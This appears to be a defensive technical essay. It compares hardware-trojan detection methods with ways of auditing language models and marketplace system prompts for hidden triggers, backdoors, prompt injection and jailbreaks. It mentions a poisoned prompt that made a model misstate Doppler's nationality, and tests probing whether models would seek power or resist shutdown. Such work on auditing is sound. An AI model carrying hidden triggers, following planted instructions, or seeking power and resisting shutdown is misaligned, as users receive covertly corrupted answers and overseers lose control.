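Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, present a method that resembles IC fingerprinting. It concerns behaviour trained into a model. The auditor starts with the suspect model and a second, public model that is presumably clean. The second model does not have to be the one from which the suspect was made, and it may even come from a different family. The auditor trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary user messages. Because these messages almost certainly don't include the trigger, the second model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then gives both models new messages and measures how far apart their activations are:

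r(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗʳᵉᶠ(x) − hₗˢᵘˢ(x)‖

Here hₗ is the list of activations at layer l for message x, "ref" is the trained reference, "sus" is the suspect, and the sum runs over the layers. A large r(x) means the suspect does something on that message that the reference did not learn.

One of the test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. On a version of the score that compares only the direction of the activations, its trigger messages were 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while messages that resembled the trigger but should not have fired it were 3.7 above. For another model, whose trigger was a fixed marker in the text, the figures were 14.9 and 6.1. The raised scores for similar messages are useful because an auditor who does not know the trigger can still see when a message comes close to it and investigate further.

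The auditor's test messages still have to cover the trigger's subject. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten messages. Most groups were general, but they specified by hand a few that related to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such messages, which is plausible for a topic like Harry Potter but less certain for an obscure one.

In its present form, the method would not reveal a poisoned prompt. Such a prompt does not change the model's parameters, so comparing the models alone would find nothing wrong.

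Haselhorst and colleagues also describe a scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) for trained-in backdoors. It tries to make the suspect model repeat poisoned examples memorised in training, then checks candidate triggers for unusual attention and next-token probabilities. The auditor only has to run the suspect model and needs no clean reference, but the scanner depends on the model having memorised the examples. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model of their own. A marketplace prompt involves no poisoned training data, so the scanner would have nothing to recover.

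### Instructions in the text

Other detectors examine how a model processes suspicious text. Most of this work concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model should treat as data, such as a web page. Attention Tracker, which Hung and colleagues published in 2025, looks for particular parts of the model in which attention shifts from the original instruction to the injected one. This requires no clean copy of the web page, but the auditor must trust the original instruction.

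*RouteGuard* (2026) applies a similar idea to agent skills, which makes it the closest of these studies to the case of a marketplace prompt. The text is poisoned, and the model is unchanged. The detector feeds both attention and hidden states to a classifier, on the view that attention alone is not enough. It does not compare the skill with a clean copy. However, each test case consists of trusted system instructions, a trusted user request and an untrusted skill. With a marketplace prompt, the system instructions are the untrusted part, so an auditor could trust only the user's question.

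Detecting suspicious text is also different from detecting its effect. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) compares five methods for finding injected instructions from a model's internal states, using the same inputs on two open-weight models. The researchers separated attacks by what the model did, and some signals matched successful attacks better than others. For ordinary prompt injection, a signal of success is often more useful, since a model may read a malicious instruction and ignore it. An auditor looking for a conditional instruction needs a signal that the instruction is present, because it has no visible effect on most questions. A detector that responds only to successful attacks would miss it until someone asked a question that triggered it. These methods do not need a clean copy of the suspect text, but those that train a classifier on hidden states need labelled examples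 of clean and malicious text.

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) studied jailbreaks, which are user messages written to get around a model's safety training. Averaged over many messages, jailbreaks produced consistent changes in particular parts of the attention pattern. The paper also compared average hidden states. Its reference for both comparisons was a set of benign messages, not a clean version of each jailbreak. A difference between two averages is not enough by itself for an auditor to classify a single prompt, just as the average power draw of a production lot cannot show that a single chip is free of trojans.

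None of these studies appears to have tested a system prompt with an unstated trigger. The text detectors check for signs of a foreign instruction or an attempt to defeat safety training, and a prompt that asks for precise answers to general-knowledge questions contains neither. If the prompt's effect comes from many small influences of wording, as in the experiments by Boix-Adsera and Tessler, the internal signals may also not change sharply at any single sentence.

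## Searching for rare triggers with test inputs

Power readings and activations help only an inspector who knows what normal ones look like. Logic testing instead compares a chip's outputs with the correct ones. This requires knowing how the design should behave, but it doesn't require a verified chip, as Dupuis, Flottes and colleagues explain in *Protection against Hardware Trojans with Logic Testing* (2018). However, logic testing can detect a trojan only if the trigger fires during the test.

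### Why factory tests miss trojans

Factory tests mainly check for "stuck-at" faults, in which a defect holds a wire permanently at 0 or 1. To find a wire stuck at 1, a tester needs an input that should set that wire to 0 and that lets the error reach an output pin. A trojan is harder to expose because several wires must have particular values at the same time to trigger it.

Dupuis and colleagues give an example in which two groups of OR gates feed an AND gate. Each group outputs 0 only when all of its inputs are 0, which rarely happens. A tester can check the AND gate for every stuck-at fault using the input pairs (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The pair (0, 0) is unnecessary, so a trojan that fires only on (0, 0) can pass a complete factory test.

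Testing every combination of signals is impractical. Dupuis and colleagues count more than four million ways to choose two, three or four signals from only 100. Jain and colleagues note that the foundry often runs the factory tests itself, so a dishonest foundry can see the test inputs and choose a trigger that none of them will activate.

Random inputs avoid that problem, but a tester needs many of them. The four-wire trigger described earlier, whose independent signals each take their rare value one time in ten, fires about once in 10,000 inputs. It has a 63 percent chance of firing at least once in 10,000 random inputs, and a 95 percent chance in about 30,000.

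The error must also reach an output. Suppose the payload changes its wire only half the time, and the wrong value reaches an output pin in a quarter of those cases. Then only one random input in 80,000 exposes the trojan, and a tester needs about 240,000 inputs for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

### MERO

In 2009, Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University published *MERO*, a method that needs fewer inputs. The name stands for "multiple excitation of rare occurrence". A tester cannot know which rare signals an attacker has combined, but can make all of them occur often, so that the attacker's combination is likely to come up by chance. The method has four steps:

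1. Simulate the clean netlist on 100,000 random inputs and record how often each internal node (a point in the circuit that carries a 0 or a 1) takes each value. A node is rare if it takes one of the two values at most 20 percent of the time.
2. Count how many rare nodes take their rare value on each random input, and sort the inputs with the highest count first.
3. Go through the inputs in that order and flip their bits one at a time. Keep a flip if it puts more rare nodes at their rare values, ignoring nodes that have already done so N times.
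4. Add the modified input to the test set if it helps at least one node that is still short of N. Stop when every rare node has taken its rare value at least N times.

Chakraborty and colleagues used N = 1,000 in most experiments. They show that the expected number of times the trigger fires grows in proportion to N and falls with each signal the attacker adds.

Suppose 5,000 modified inputs put each of the four signals above at its rare value 1,000 times, or one time in five. If the signals are still independent, all four take their rare values together once in 625 inputs on average, so the trigger fires about eight times in total. With 5,000 random inputs, it would fire 0.5 times on average.

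The researchers tried the method in simulation on eight small public test circuits with between 1,010 and 6,500 nodes. For each circuit they generated up to 100,000 random trojans with triggers built from rare nodes, and discarded those whose trigger could never fire. The table gives the average percentage of trojans that each set of inputs triggered, and the percentage it detected because the error also reached an output.

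| Test inputs | Two-signal triggers fired | Two-signal trojans detected | Four-signal triggers fired | Four-signal trojans detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck-at tests | 74.6 | 58.1 | 19.7 | 13.4 |
| 100,000 random inputs | 98.8 | 88.2 | 88.7 | 72.3 |
| MERO | 99.4 | 94.0 | 93.5 | 82.8 |

The stuck-at tests missed most of the four-signal trojans. MERO detected more trojans than the random inputs did and used about 85 percent fewer inputs, an average of 14,534 per circuit.

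MERO's higher average detection rate for four-signal trojans comes entirely from two circuits, where MERO raised the rate from 30 to 90 percent and from 38 to 68 percent. On the other six circuits, MERO detected 84 percent on average and the random inputs detected 85 percent, so MERO's only benefit there was a shorter test.

On three circuits, MERO also detected 87.7 percent of sequential trojans with a 32-state counter, compared with 78.2 percent for random inputs. Trojans with longer counters would be harder to detect, and Jain and colleagues conclude that logic tests cannot detect sequential and analog trojans in general.

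These detection rates depend on the assumption that the attacker builds the trigger from rare signals. Dupuis and colleagues consider that assumption very restrictive, since a combination of many ordinary signals can also be rare. The tester also needs a clean netlist to find the rare nodes, so MERO suits a buyer who distrusts only the foundry.

### Covering every short pattern

Combinatorial testing does not need the netlist, but it assumes that the trigger depends on only a few bits of the chip's input. *Combinatorial Security Testing* (Simos, 2015) describes its use on a circuit for AES, a standard encryption method, with a 128-bit key. When eight specific bits of the key were all 1, the trojan made the circuit decrypt instead of encrypt, or the reverse.

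An attacker can build an eight-bit trigger in about 366 trillion ways by choosing eight positions in the key and a 0 or 1 for each. Each test key contains one pattern at every choice of eight positions, so it tests about 1.4 trillion of these triggers, and covering them all takes at least 256 keys. Simos and colleagues used 17,544 keys, arranged in a covering array, a table of inputs that contains every short pattern at least once. For two-bit triggers, 11 keys cover all 32,512 possibilities.

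The 17,544 keys fired the trojan 178 times on an AES design for an FPGA board. In *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic*, Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos then varied the trigger's bit positions and patterns in simulation. The same keys fired each of the eight-bit trojans they report between 43 and 272 times. A set of only 720 inputs, which guarantees coverage only of six-bit patterns, still fired each of these trojans at least once.

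Random sets of the same size fired the trojans about as often. A covering array has the advantage of guaranteeing that every pattern of a given size appears, which matters most for small sets. Eleven random inputs missed 1,649 of the 32,512 two-bit patterns, about 5 percent. With 17,544 inputs, the guarantee adds almost nothing, because a random set that large would almost certainly contain all 366 trillion eight-bit patterns. A random input contains a given eight-bit pattern with probability 1/256, so the chance that all 17,544 lack it is about 1 in 10^30.

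After a test exposes a trojan, an inspector may want to know which bits activate it. SBA Research's *Locating Hardware Trojans Using Combinatorial Testing for Cryptographic Circuits* (2022) describes a method for identifying them from the test inputs and their results. In experiments on AES, the method located trojans with triggers of up to eight bits.

Combinatorial testing needs only a trusted implementation of AES as a reference, which can be software. AES is a public standard, so even the buyer of an off-the-shelf chip can compare the chip's outputs with the reference's. But the method depends on the trigger being short. A random input fires a trigger that reads 64 bits with probability 1 in 2^64, or about 1 in 18 billion billion.

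### What a clean run of queries shows

An auditor of a hosted assistant can also send inputs and read outputs without seeing inside. Suppose n independent queries reveal no fault. If the true fault rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the fault rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The same arithmetic gave the figure of 30,000 random inputs for a trigger that fires once in 10,000.

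*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this rule to tests for harmful replies. If a model gives no harmful replies to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful replies is 0.57 percent. With 2,100 prompts, the bound is 0.14 percent. The paper also calculates that a model that gives a harmful reply to one prompt in 1,000 has a 73.1 percent chance of a perfect score on 313 prompts. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes about 3,000 prompts, more than in any of the eight test sets the paper reviewed.

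The bound applies only to the kind of queries the auditor sampled. A thousand clean answers to history questions put an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the fault rate for history questions, but no bound on the rate for medical questions.

The queries also have to be independent. Asking one question a thousand times tests only the model's consistency on that question. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that AI developers count their trials in different ways. The OpenAI result it examined came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each. Some reports gave a rate of 0 percent without the number of trials, so readers cannot calculate a bound.

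Even a very low bound may leave room for a poisoned prompt. Suppose the prompt targets a question that makes up one in 100,000 user queries. An auditor who samples from the same queries needs about 300,000 samples for a 95 percent chance of drawing that question at least once. Ten million user queries would include it about 100 times.

That calculation assumes that any wording of the question fires the trigger. A trigger that covers paraphrases, like those in Pham and Le's study, is easier to hit than one that requires an exact string. If only one exact wording fired the trigger, and one in a thousand people who asked the question used it, the auditor would need about 300 million queries.

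### What a prompt lacks

MERO starts from a list of a circuit's internal nodes and the rare value at each. No such list exists for a prompt, which has no gates. The model that reads the prompt has activations, but these vary continuously, and no one has listed the values that a hidden instruction would produce.

Combinatorial testing depends on a bounded input space. Each bit of a 128-bit AES key has only two possible values, so 11 test keys cover every combination of values for any two bits. A question can have any length, and each token in it may be any of perhaps 100,000. Covering every pair of tokens in a ten-token question would take at least ten billion queries, most of them gibberish.

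Both chip methods also depend on the tester knowing the correct output. Some questions, such as whom to vote for, have no agreed answer. Even when a question has a correct answer, a language model can get it wrong without a trigger, unlike a clean chip. If the model normally errs on 5 percent of questions, 10,000 queries will produce about 500 ordinary errors, and an auditor would have to pick out the few, if any, that the trigger caused. The 3/n bound would not apply either, because it holds only when a test produces no errors.

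*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) deals with tests that do find failures. It sorts the failures into types and puts an upper bound on the chance that the next session will show a new type. Such estimates rely on the number of types seen exactly once. If 3,000 sessions include six such types, a rough estimate of that chance is 6/3,000, or 0.2 percent. An upper bound adds a margin for sampling error. The paper checks its bound in 1,000 simulated tests, each with 3,000 draws from a collection of 4,961 coding sessions, so that the true chance is known.

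For a poisoned prompt, much would depend on how the auditor defined the types. A false answer about Doppler's nationality looks like any other factual error, so an auditor who had already seen factual errors would probably not count it as a new type.

### Rare replies to a known question

Since 2025, researchers have developed ways to estimate language-model failure rates that are too low to measure directly. Most of this work concerns failures that are rare among a model's replies to a single question. Because replies vary from run to run, the same question can produce thousands of harmless replies and then a harmful one.

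Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful replies to 1.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0 percent of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share of requests with a harmful reply rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

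To avoid sampling so many replies, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's activations to make harmful replies more common, sampled k replies from the altered model, and corrected for the alteration:

estimated rate = (1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here h is 1 if reply xᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, p is the original model's probability of writing that reply, and q is the altered model's. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a harmful reply, each occurrence of that reply counts as a thousandth. The estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

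The method can fail if the altered model seldom writes a kind of harmful reply that the original model writes. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that a few replies may then have enormous weights, or the estimate may collapse.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found that importance sampling estimated the failure rate in one coding task at about 1 percent of its true value. Their method starts with two versions of a model, before and after training that makes a failure rarer. It reverses the effect of that training on the model's next-token probabilities, then continues in the same direction past the original model until failures are common. It then extrapolates back to the two real versions, assuming that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line.

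In the main example, Qwen3-8B had to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. Two thousand samples from either version usually contained no failures. After amplification, 124 of 1,024 samples failed, which was enough to estimate both rates. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. All 41 involved short pieces of code and one model family.

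Other methods use only the original model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly shifts sampling effort to unfinished replies that seem more likely to end in the rare event. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) edits a reply step by step and accepts or rejects each edit.

These methods all start with a question the tester already has, so they don't help an auditor find the question that a poisoned prompt targets. That question is rare among users' queries, but the model answers it wrongly much of the time. Once the auditor has found it, a few samples may be enough to reveal the problem.

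Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, rewording raised Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19 percent. A clean result on one wording of a query is therefore weak evidence about another, even when no one has poisoned the prompt.

### Failures that are rare among questions

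Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate the probability that a random input makes a small model produce a particular token, when the true probability is between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Methods that search through possible texts often find no input that produces the token, so they estimate the probability as zero.

Parulekar and Liu search through the model's activations instead. They break the rare event into a series of less rare steps, each of which brings the activations closer to producing the token, so the search can concentrate on one step at a time. If one random input in ten reaches the first step, and one in ten of the inputs at each step reaches the next, then an event at the sixth step has a probability of one in a million. In models with one and four layers, their method was more accurate than the best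 earlier method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. In a two-layer model, the two methods were almost equally accurate.

The models are tiny by current standards. The tester also has to specify the token and the distribution of inputs, but an auditor usually does not know which false answer to look for. Because the method searches activations rather than texts, it gives the auditor a probability but no question to check.

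In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small sample of queries to forecast the worst result in a much larger one. For each query they measure p, the probability that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. Among the riskiest queries, −ln p tends to shrink by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of queries.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a failure probability p of 0.001 and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 0.01. This tenfold increase in queries divides −ln p by 1.5, from 6.9 to 4.6. If each further tenfold increase does the same, −ln p falls to 3.07 for 10,000 queries (p ≈ 0.05) and 2.05 for 100,000 (p ≈ 0.13). A tester who had never seen a query with more than a 1 percent chance of failure could therefore forecast one with a 13 percent chance.

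In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all sample sizes, their forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model.

In another experiment, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts for assistants with various jobs and personalities. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions that tested, for example, whether it would seek power or resist being shut down. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of the unwanted answer among as many as 90,000 prompts. Their average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the simpler forecasting model.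 Their error was larger, at 0.14, when no prompt in the sample had pushed that probability above 0.5.

Of these studies, this one is the closest to a prompt marketplace, but the researchers chose the questions in advance and did not deliberately poison any prompts. The forecasts also require the small and large samples to come from the same distribution, and they assume that the riskiest queries continue a trend visible in the small sample. An attacker who poisons a prompt tries to change the answer to a target question and leave all other answers unchanged. If the attacker succeeds, the answers to ordinary questions could follow a smooth trend that gives no warning of the target question.

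## Comparing finished chips with their design files

Logic testing finds a trojan only if some input fires the trigger. An inspector who photographs a chip's gates and compares them with the design file can find a trojan without firing its trigger. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the few public trials of this approach, by researchers from Bochum, Louvain and the German federal police.

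### Altering the file instead of the chip

To reduce bias, the researchers split into a red team, which made the changes, and a blue team, which searched for them without knowing what or where they were. They had both the finished chips and the design files because Thorben Moos had designed the chips for his doctorate, according to the press release *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (Ruhr University Bochum, 2023). The four chips came from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre generations of manufacturing, where a smaller number means smaller, more tightly packed gates.

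No one can add a gate to a finished chip, so Moos altered the design files instead. The blue team's task was the same as if the chip had been altered, because the file still listed a different gate from the one on the chip.

A chip of this kind consists mostly of standard cells, ready-made layouts for gates and other small circuits. Filler cells occupy the gaps and perform no logic. The team released its images and altered files as *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*. The dataset's description lists ten changes per chip. In four places, the file had a filler cell where the chip had a working gate, as if a foundry had added the gate. In the other six, the file had a different gate of the same size, as if a foundry had replaced the original. The four chips had 3,410,580 cells in total, so the red team changed about one in 85,000 cells in the files.

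### Imaging and matching

The cells lie underneath the chip's wiring, so the blue team worked from the back. They removed silicon by milling and then chemical etching, and took several thousand overlapping pictures with a scanning electron microscope. Vias, the small metal connections from a cell to the wiring, appear as bright dots in these pictures. Most types of gate have their own pattern of dots, while a filler cell has almost none.

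Software joined the pictures into one large image, and the researchers laid the design file over it. The image was mirrored because it showed the back of the chip, and small joining errors had stretched it into a slight trapezoid. After correcting for both, the researchers still had to adjust the alignment by eye. The instructions for emsec's *ChipSuite*, the software the team published, advise users to spend no more than a day on this.

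The software then cut out the picture of each cell. Where the file showed a filler cell, the software looked for vias, which would mean the chip had a gate there. Where the file listed a gate, the software compared the cell's picture with that of another cell with the same label. If that comparison could not tell similar gates apart, the software compared only the vias. The design file therefore had to supply each cell's position and type, but not its picture.

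### What the blue team found

The table gives the results for each chip from Puschner and colleagues.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added gates found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced gates found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
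| Computing time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, a detection rate of 92.5 percent. All three misses were replaced gates on the 28 nm chip. That chip had only six replaced gates, so the 50 percent detection rate for them is a rough estimate.

An inspector can reject a chip without finding every change. If a trojan consisted of three replaced gates and the inspector had an independent 50 percent chance of finding each, the chance of finding at least one would be 87.5 percent.

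The software raised 517 false alarms, or about one for every 6,600 clean cells. Ruhr University Bochum rounds this to 500 but gives the number of cells as "more than 1.5 million", which overstates the rate. Because altered cells were so rare, only one in 15 flagged cells had actually been altered. That is tolerable here because a person can check a flagged cell by looking at its picture. Checking all 554 at a minute each would take about nine hours. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms, and a clean room would prevent many of those.

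Imaging the four chips took about 146 hours, and the software ran for another 14. The talk *Unlocking Hardware Security*, by Walendy, e7p and Becker, notes that ordinary computers are enough for the analysis but the imaging requires advanced laboratory equipment. The chips were small, and the team examined less than 6 square millimetres in total. At the pace of the 28 nm chip, imaging a 100-square-millimetre processor would take one microscope about five months.

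The preparation destroys the chip, so a buyer can inspect only a sample. If the foundry altered the masks, every chip contains the trojan and inspecting one is enough. If someone altered one chip in ten, a random sample of five would include an altered chip only 41 percent of the time.

### Deciding which version is wrong

The software finds differences between a chip and its design file, but it cannot determine which one someone tampered with. In this experiment the files were altered and the chips were clean, but altering the chips instead would have produced the same output. An inspector who finds a mismatch blames the chip only because they had already decided to trust the file.

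Puschner and colleagues explicitly assume that the original layout is free of backdoors, which leaves manufacture and transport as the main threats. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* and list the threats it excludes: dishonest employees at the design house, compromised design software and malicious bought-in cores. The comparison cannot reveal a trojan from any of these sources, because the design file contains it too.

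The assumption is reasonable in the untrusted-foundry case, which Asadizanjani and Tehranipoor describe as common for organisations that design the whole chip themselves. Such an organisation completes its design file before the foundry has any chance to interfere.

### Changes that the images may not show

Even with a trustworthy design file, the comparison reveals only changes visible in the images. Pictures of the cells taken from the back of the chip would not show a change made only in the wiring layers above them. A foundry could also alter the silicon of a transistor without changing its shape.

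The silicon in a transistor contains small amounts of other elements, called dopants, which determine how each region conducts. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed that changing the dopant type in a few existing transistors is enough to make a trojan. This change adds no gates and leaves every wiring layer looking the same. In one example, they weakened a random number generator based on an Intel design. Its 128-bit numbers should have been practically impossible to guess, but the trojan's owner would need to try only about 4.3 billion possibilities. The output still passed a standard set of statistical tests for randomness.

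Becker and colleagues pointed out that this also undermines tests that need a golden chip. In the fingerprinting method of Agrawal and colleagues, an inspector takes some chips apart to check them for trojans. If the inspector cannot see a change in the dopants, an infected chip could become the standard for all the others.

Becker and colleagues (2013) believed that optical inspection could not in practice detect trojans made by changing the dopants in a chip's transistors. *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara et al., 2014) showed that an electron microscope can distinguish the dopants. The microscope's beam knocks electrons out of the chip's surface, leaving it positively charged. A contact connected to a large conducting region regains electrons quickly and looks bright, while a contact with a poor supply of electrons stays charged and looks dark. The type of dopant affects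 the contact's brightness because it affects the size of the conducting region.

Sugawara and colleagues tested this on a 180 nm test chip whose cells had functions that depended on their dopants, a technique meant to protect circuits from reverse engineering. All four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon looked different. However, the inspector has to photograph an additional layer, and telling all four combinations apart takes four times the magnification in each direction, which can require up to 16 times as many pictures. The researchers estimated that covering a small encryption circuit would take 77 pictures at the lower magnification and could take about 1,200 at the higher one.

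The 2014 result shows that dopant changes are detectable, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that looking for them across a large modern chip would be extremely costly. Engineers who look for manufacturing faults are still improving the technique. *High-Quality Passive Voltage Contrast Imaging* (2026) describes a system that combines polishing and imaging so that samples don't pick up contamination from open air on the way to the microscope.

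### Gates that look alike

The misses on the 28 nm chip may have happened because the images were too poor, which a better microscope would solve, or because some of the gates look alike. Dorschel and colleagues reused the Bochum images to find out which.

The researchers first removed most of the noise from the pictures by lining up 50 examples of each type of cell from the same chip and keeping only the vias that appeared in a majority. If each picture independently has an 80 percent chance of showing a given via, the chance that the via won't appear in a majority of the 50 is about two in a million.

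They then compared every pair of cell types that had the same width but different functions. If A and B are the sets of via positions in two cells, the similarity is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The score for two cells is the number of positions they share, divided by the number of positions that occur in either. Two cells that share 12 of 16 positions score 0.75, and cells with identical patterns score 1.

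The average similarity was between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three older chips and 0.50 on the 28 nm chip. Five pairs of cell types on the 28 nm chip had identical patterns, compared with one pair each on the 90 and 40 nm chips and none on the 65 nm chip, where the closest pairs scored 0.97. Since averaging had removed most of the noise, Dorschel and colleagues concluded that the cells themselves are harder to tell apart in the smallest generation. They expect the trend to continue in newer generations, though they studied only one 28 nm library.

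Most of the look-alikes are opposites, such as a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged, and an inverter, which outputs the reverse. Some pairs have their vias in exactly the same places, so a foundry could swap them without moving a wire. To show that such a swap could matter, the researchers altered the design of a small open processor to treat every program as fully privileged. They had to replace three cells in a 65 nm version and two in a 28 nm version. They did not manufacture either version. The trojan had no trigger, so an ordinary test of the processor's access controls could expose it. Adding a trigger would require many more replacements.

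The figure of 37 out of 40 comes from replacements that the red team chose at random, and most pairs of cells look quite different. An attacker who knew the cell library could instead choose look-alikes, for which the detection rate would be close to zero. The earlier calculation for a trojan of three replaced gates also fails in this case, because an inspector who cannot see one such replacement will probably miss the others.

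Dorschel and colleagues also built a better detector, which flags a cell when another type's via pattern fits the picture clearly better than that of the type named in the file. A speck of dust usually makes every type fit worse, so it is less likely to cause a false alarm. This detector found all 24 of the red team's replaced gates, including the three the blue team had missed. False alarms about replaced gates fell from 136 to 30 on the 90 nm chip and from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip. They rose from 11 to 16 on the 40 nm chip, and from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65 nm chip, where the software misidentified bright flaws in the images as vias.

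A detector that relies on vias cannot distinguish cells with identical vias, but a designer can avoid using those cells. Excluding the nine cell types in the five identical 28 nm pairs made the processor 0.013 percent larger and its timing 0.047 percent worse. A foundry could still insert an excluded cell, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced.

### The same comparison on text

This kind of comparison is easy for a prompt. An auditor can keep a copy of the reviewed text and have software compare it with the current version, character by character. This takes a fraction of a second and shows every place where the two versions differ. The auditor can check every copy this way, whereas a chip buyer destroys each chip examined and learns nothing directly about the rest.

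The auditor can store a cryptographic hash, a short code that software computes from a file, instead of the whole text. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different code, and with a sound hash function no one can feasibly write a second text that has the same code. Chip designers can protect their files in the same way. Dorschel and colleagues recommend integrity checks on the layout file when the designer submits it to the foundry, as a baseline before any inspection of the chips. A finished chip cannot be hashed, so the buyer needs a microscope to compare it with the design file.

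Text has look-alikes too. A Cyrillic "а" looks the same as a Latin "a" in most fonts, and some characters are invisible. A human reader may overlook such a change, but it alters the hash because a computer treats these as different characters. Harmless edits are a more common problem. An extra space at the end of a line also changes the hash, so a mismatch shows that the text has changed but not whether the change matters.

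The auditor has to keep the reference somewhere the author cannot alter it. If a marketplace displays the hash beside the prompt and recalculates it after each edit, the hash will always match the prompt. Users of a hosted assistant with hidden instructions have no text to hash and must rely on the platform.

A matching prompt also does not guarantee matching behaviour. The provider can replace the model, and the software around the model can add text, as with the chat templates that Fogel and colleagues studied. An auditor who runs an open-weight model can hash the model file and the template along with the prompt, but a customer of a hosted service usually cannot.

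### Integrity and intent

A hash tests integrity, meaning whether a text is still the one the auditor reviewed. This is useful when an author might change the text later, as has happened with agent skills. A matching hash is no evidence about the author's intent, so the reviewed text could have been dishonest from the start.

The prompt that made DeepSeek-7B call Christian Doppler a German does not mention him, so a careful reader could easily approve it. If that reader stored the prompt's hash, every later check would correctly confirm that the prompt had not changed, and the model would keep giving the wrong answer.

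A company that designs its own chip can learn more from a match with the original than the buyer of a marketplace prompt can, because the company wrote the original. It decides what the chip should do and writes the design file before handing it to an outside manufacturer, so a chip that matches the file does what the company designed it to do. The prompt buyer has little need to worry about faulty copies, since copying text takes no special skill or equipment, but a stranger wrote the original, and a perfect copy contains whatever that stranger put in it.

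The difference lies in who wrote the original, not in whether the product is a chip or a text. A company that writes its own system prompt and pays a contractor to run it is in the same position as the chip designer. If the company can read the prompt the contractor installed, it can compare that prompt with its own version, and any change it did not request is suspect.

If the buyer of a marketplace prompt wrote their own prompt for the same job to serve as a trusted original, the two texts would differ almost everywhere, even if the seller were honest. A chip's layout file specifies every cell, so a single wrong cell is evidence of tampering, but a description such as "a history tutor that gives short answers" leaves nearly all of the wording open. Comparing meaning instead of wording would not solve this, since Boix-Adsera and Tessler reversed a model's answer by rewording a story without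 changing its meaning.

Many chip companies also lack a fully trusted original, because the file they send to the foundry contains cores bought from outside vendors.

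## Analysing bought-in circuit designs with no trusted copy

A company that buys a soft core can read every line of its code, but the only copy comes from the vendor, who may be the attacker. With no trusted copy to compare it against, an analyst can look for wires that seldom affect the rest of the circuit. Most trojans have such wires in their triggers, because a trojan has to stay hidden during the buyer's tests. In 2013, Waksman, Suozzo and Sethumadhavan of Columbia University published FANCI (Functional Analysis for Nearly-Unused Circuit Identification), a tool that searches a design for such wires.

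### Control values

FANCI measures how much one wire affects another. Take a wire w whose value depends on n inputs. The control value of one input on w is the share of settings of the other inputs in which flipping that input changes w:

control value = (settings of the other inputs in which the flip changes w) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

An input that always matters has a control value of 1, and an input that never matters has a control value of 0.

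A 32-bit comparator outputs 1 when a 32-bit number equals a fixed value, and 0 otherwise. Flipping one bit changes the output only if the other 31 bits match. They match in one of their 2^31 possible settings, so each bit has a control value of 2^-31, or about one in 2.1 billion.

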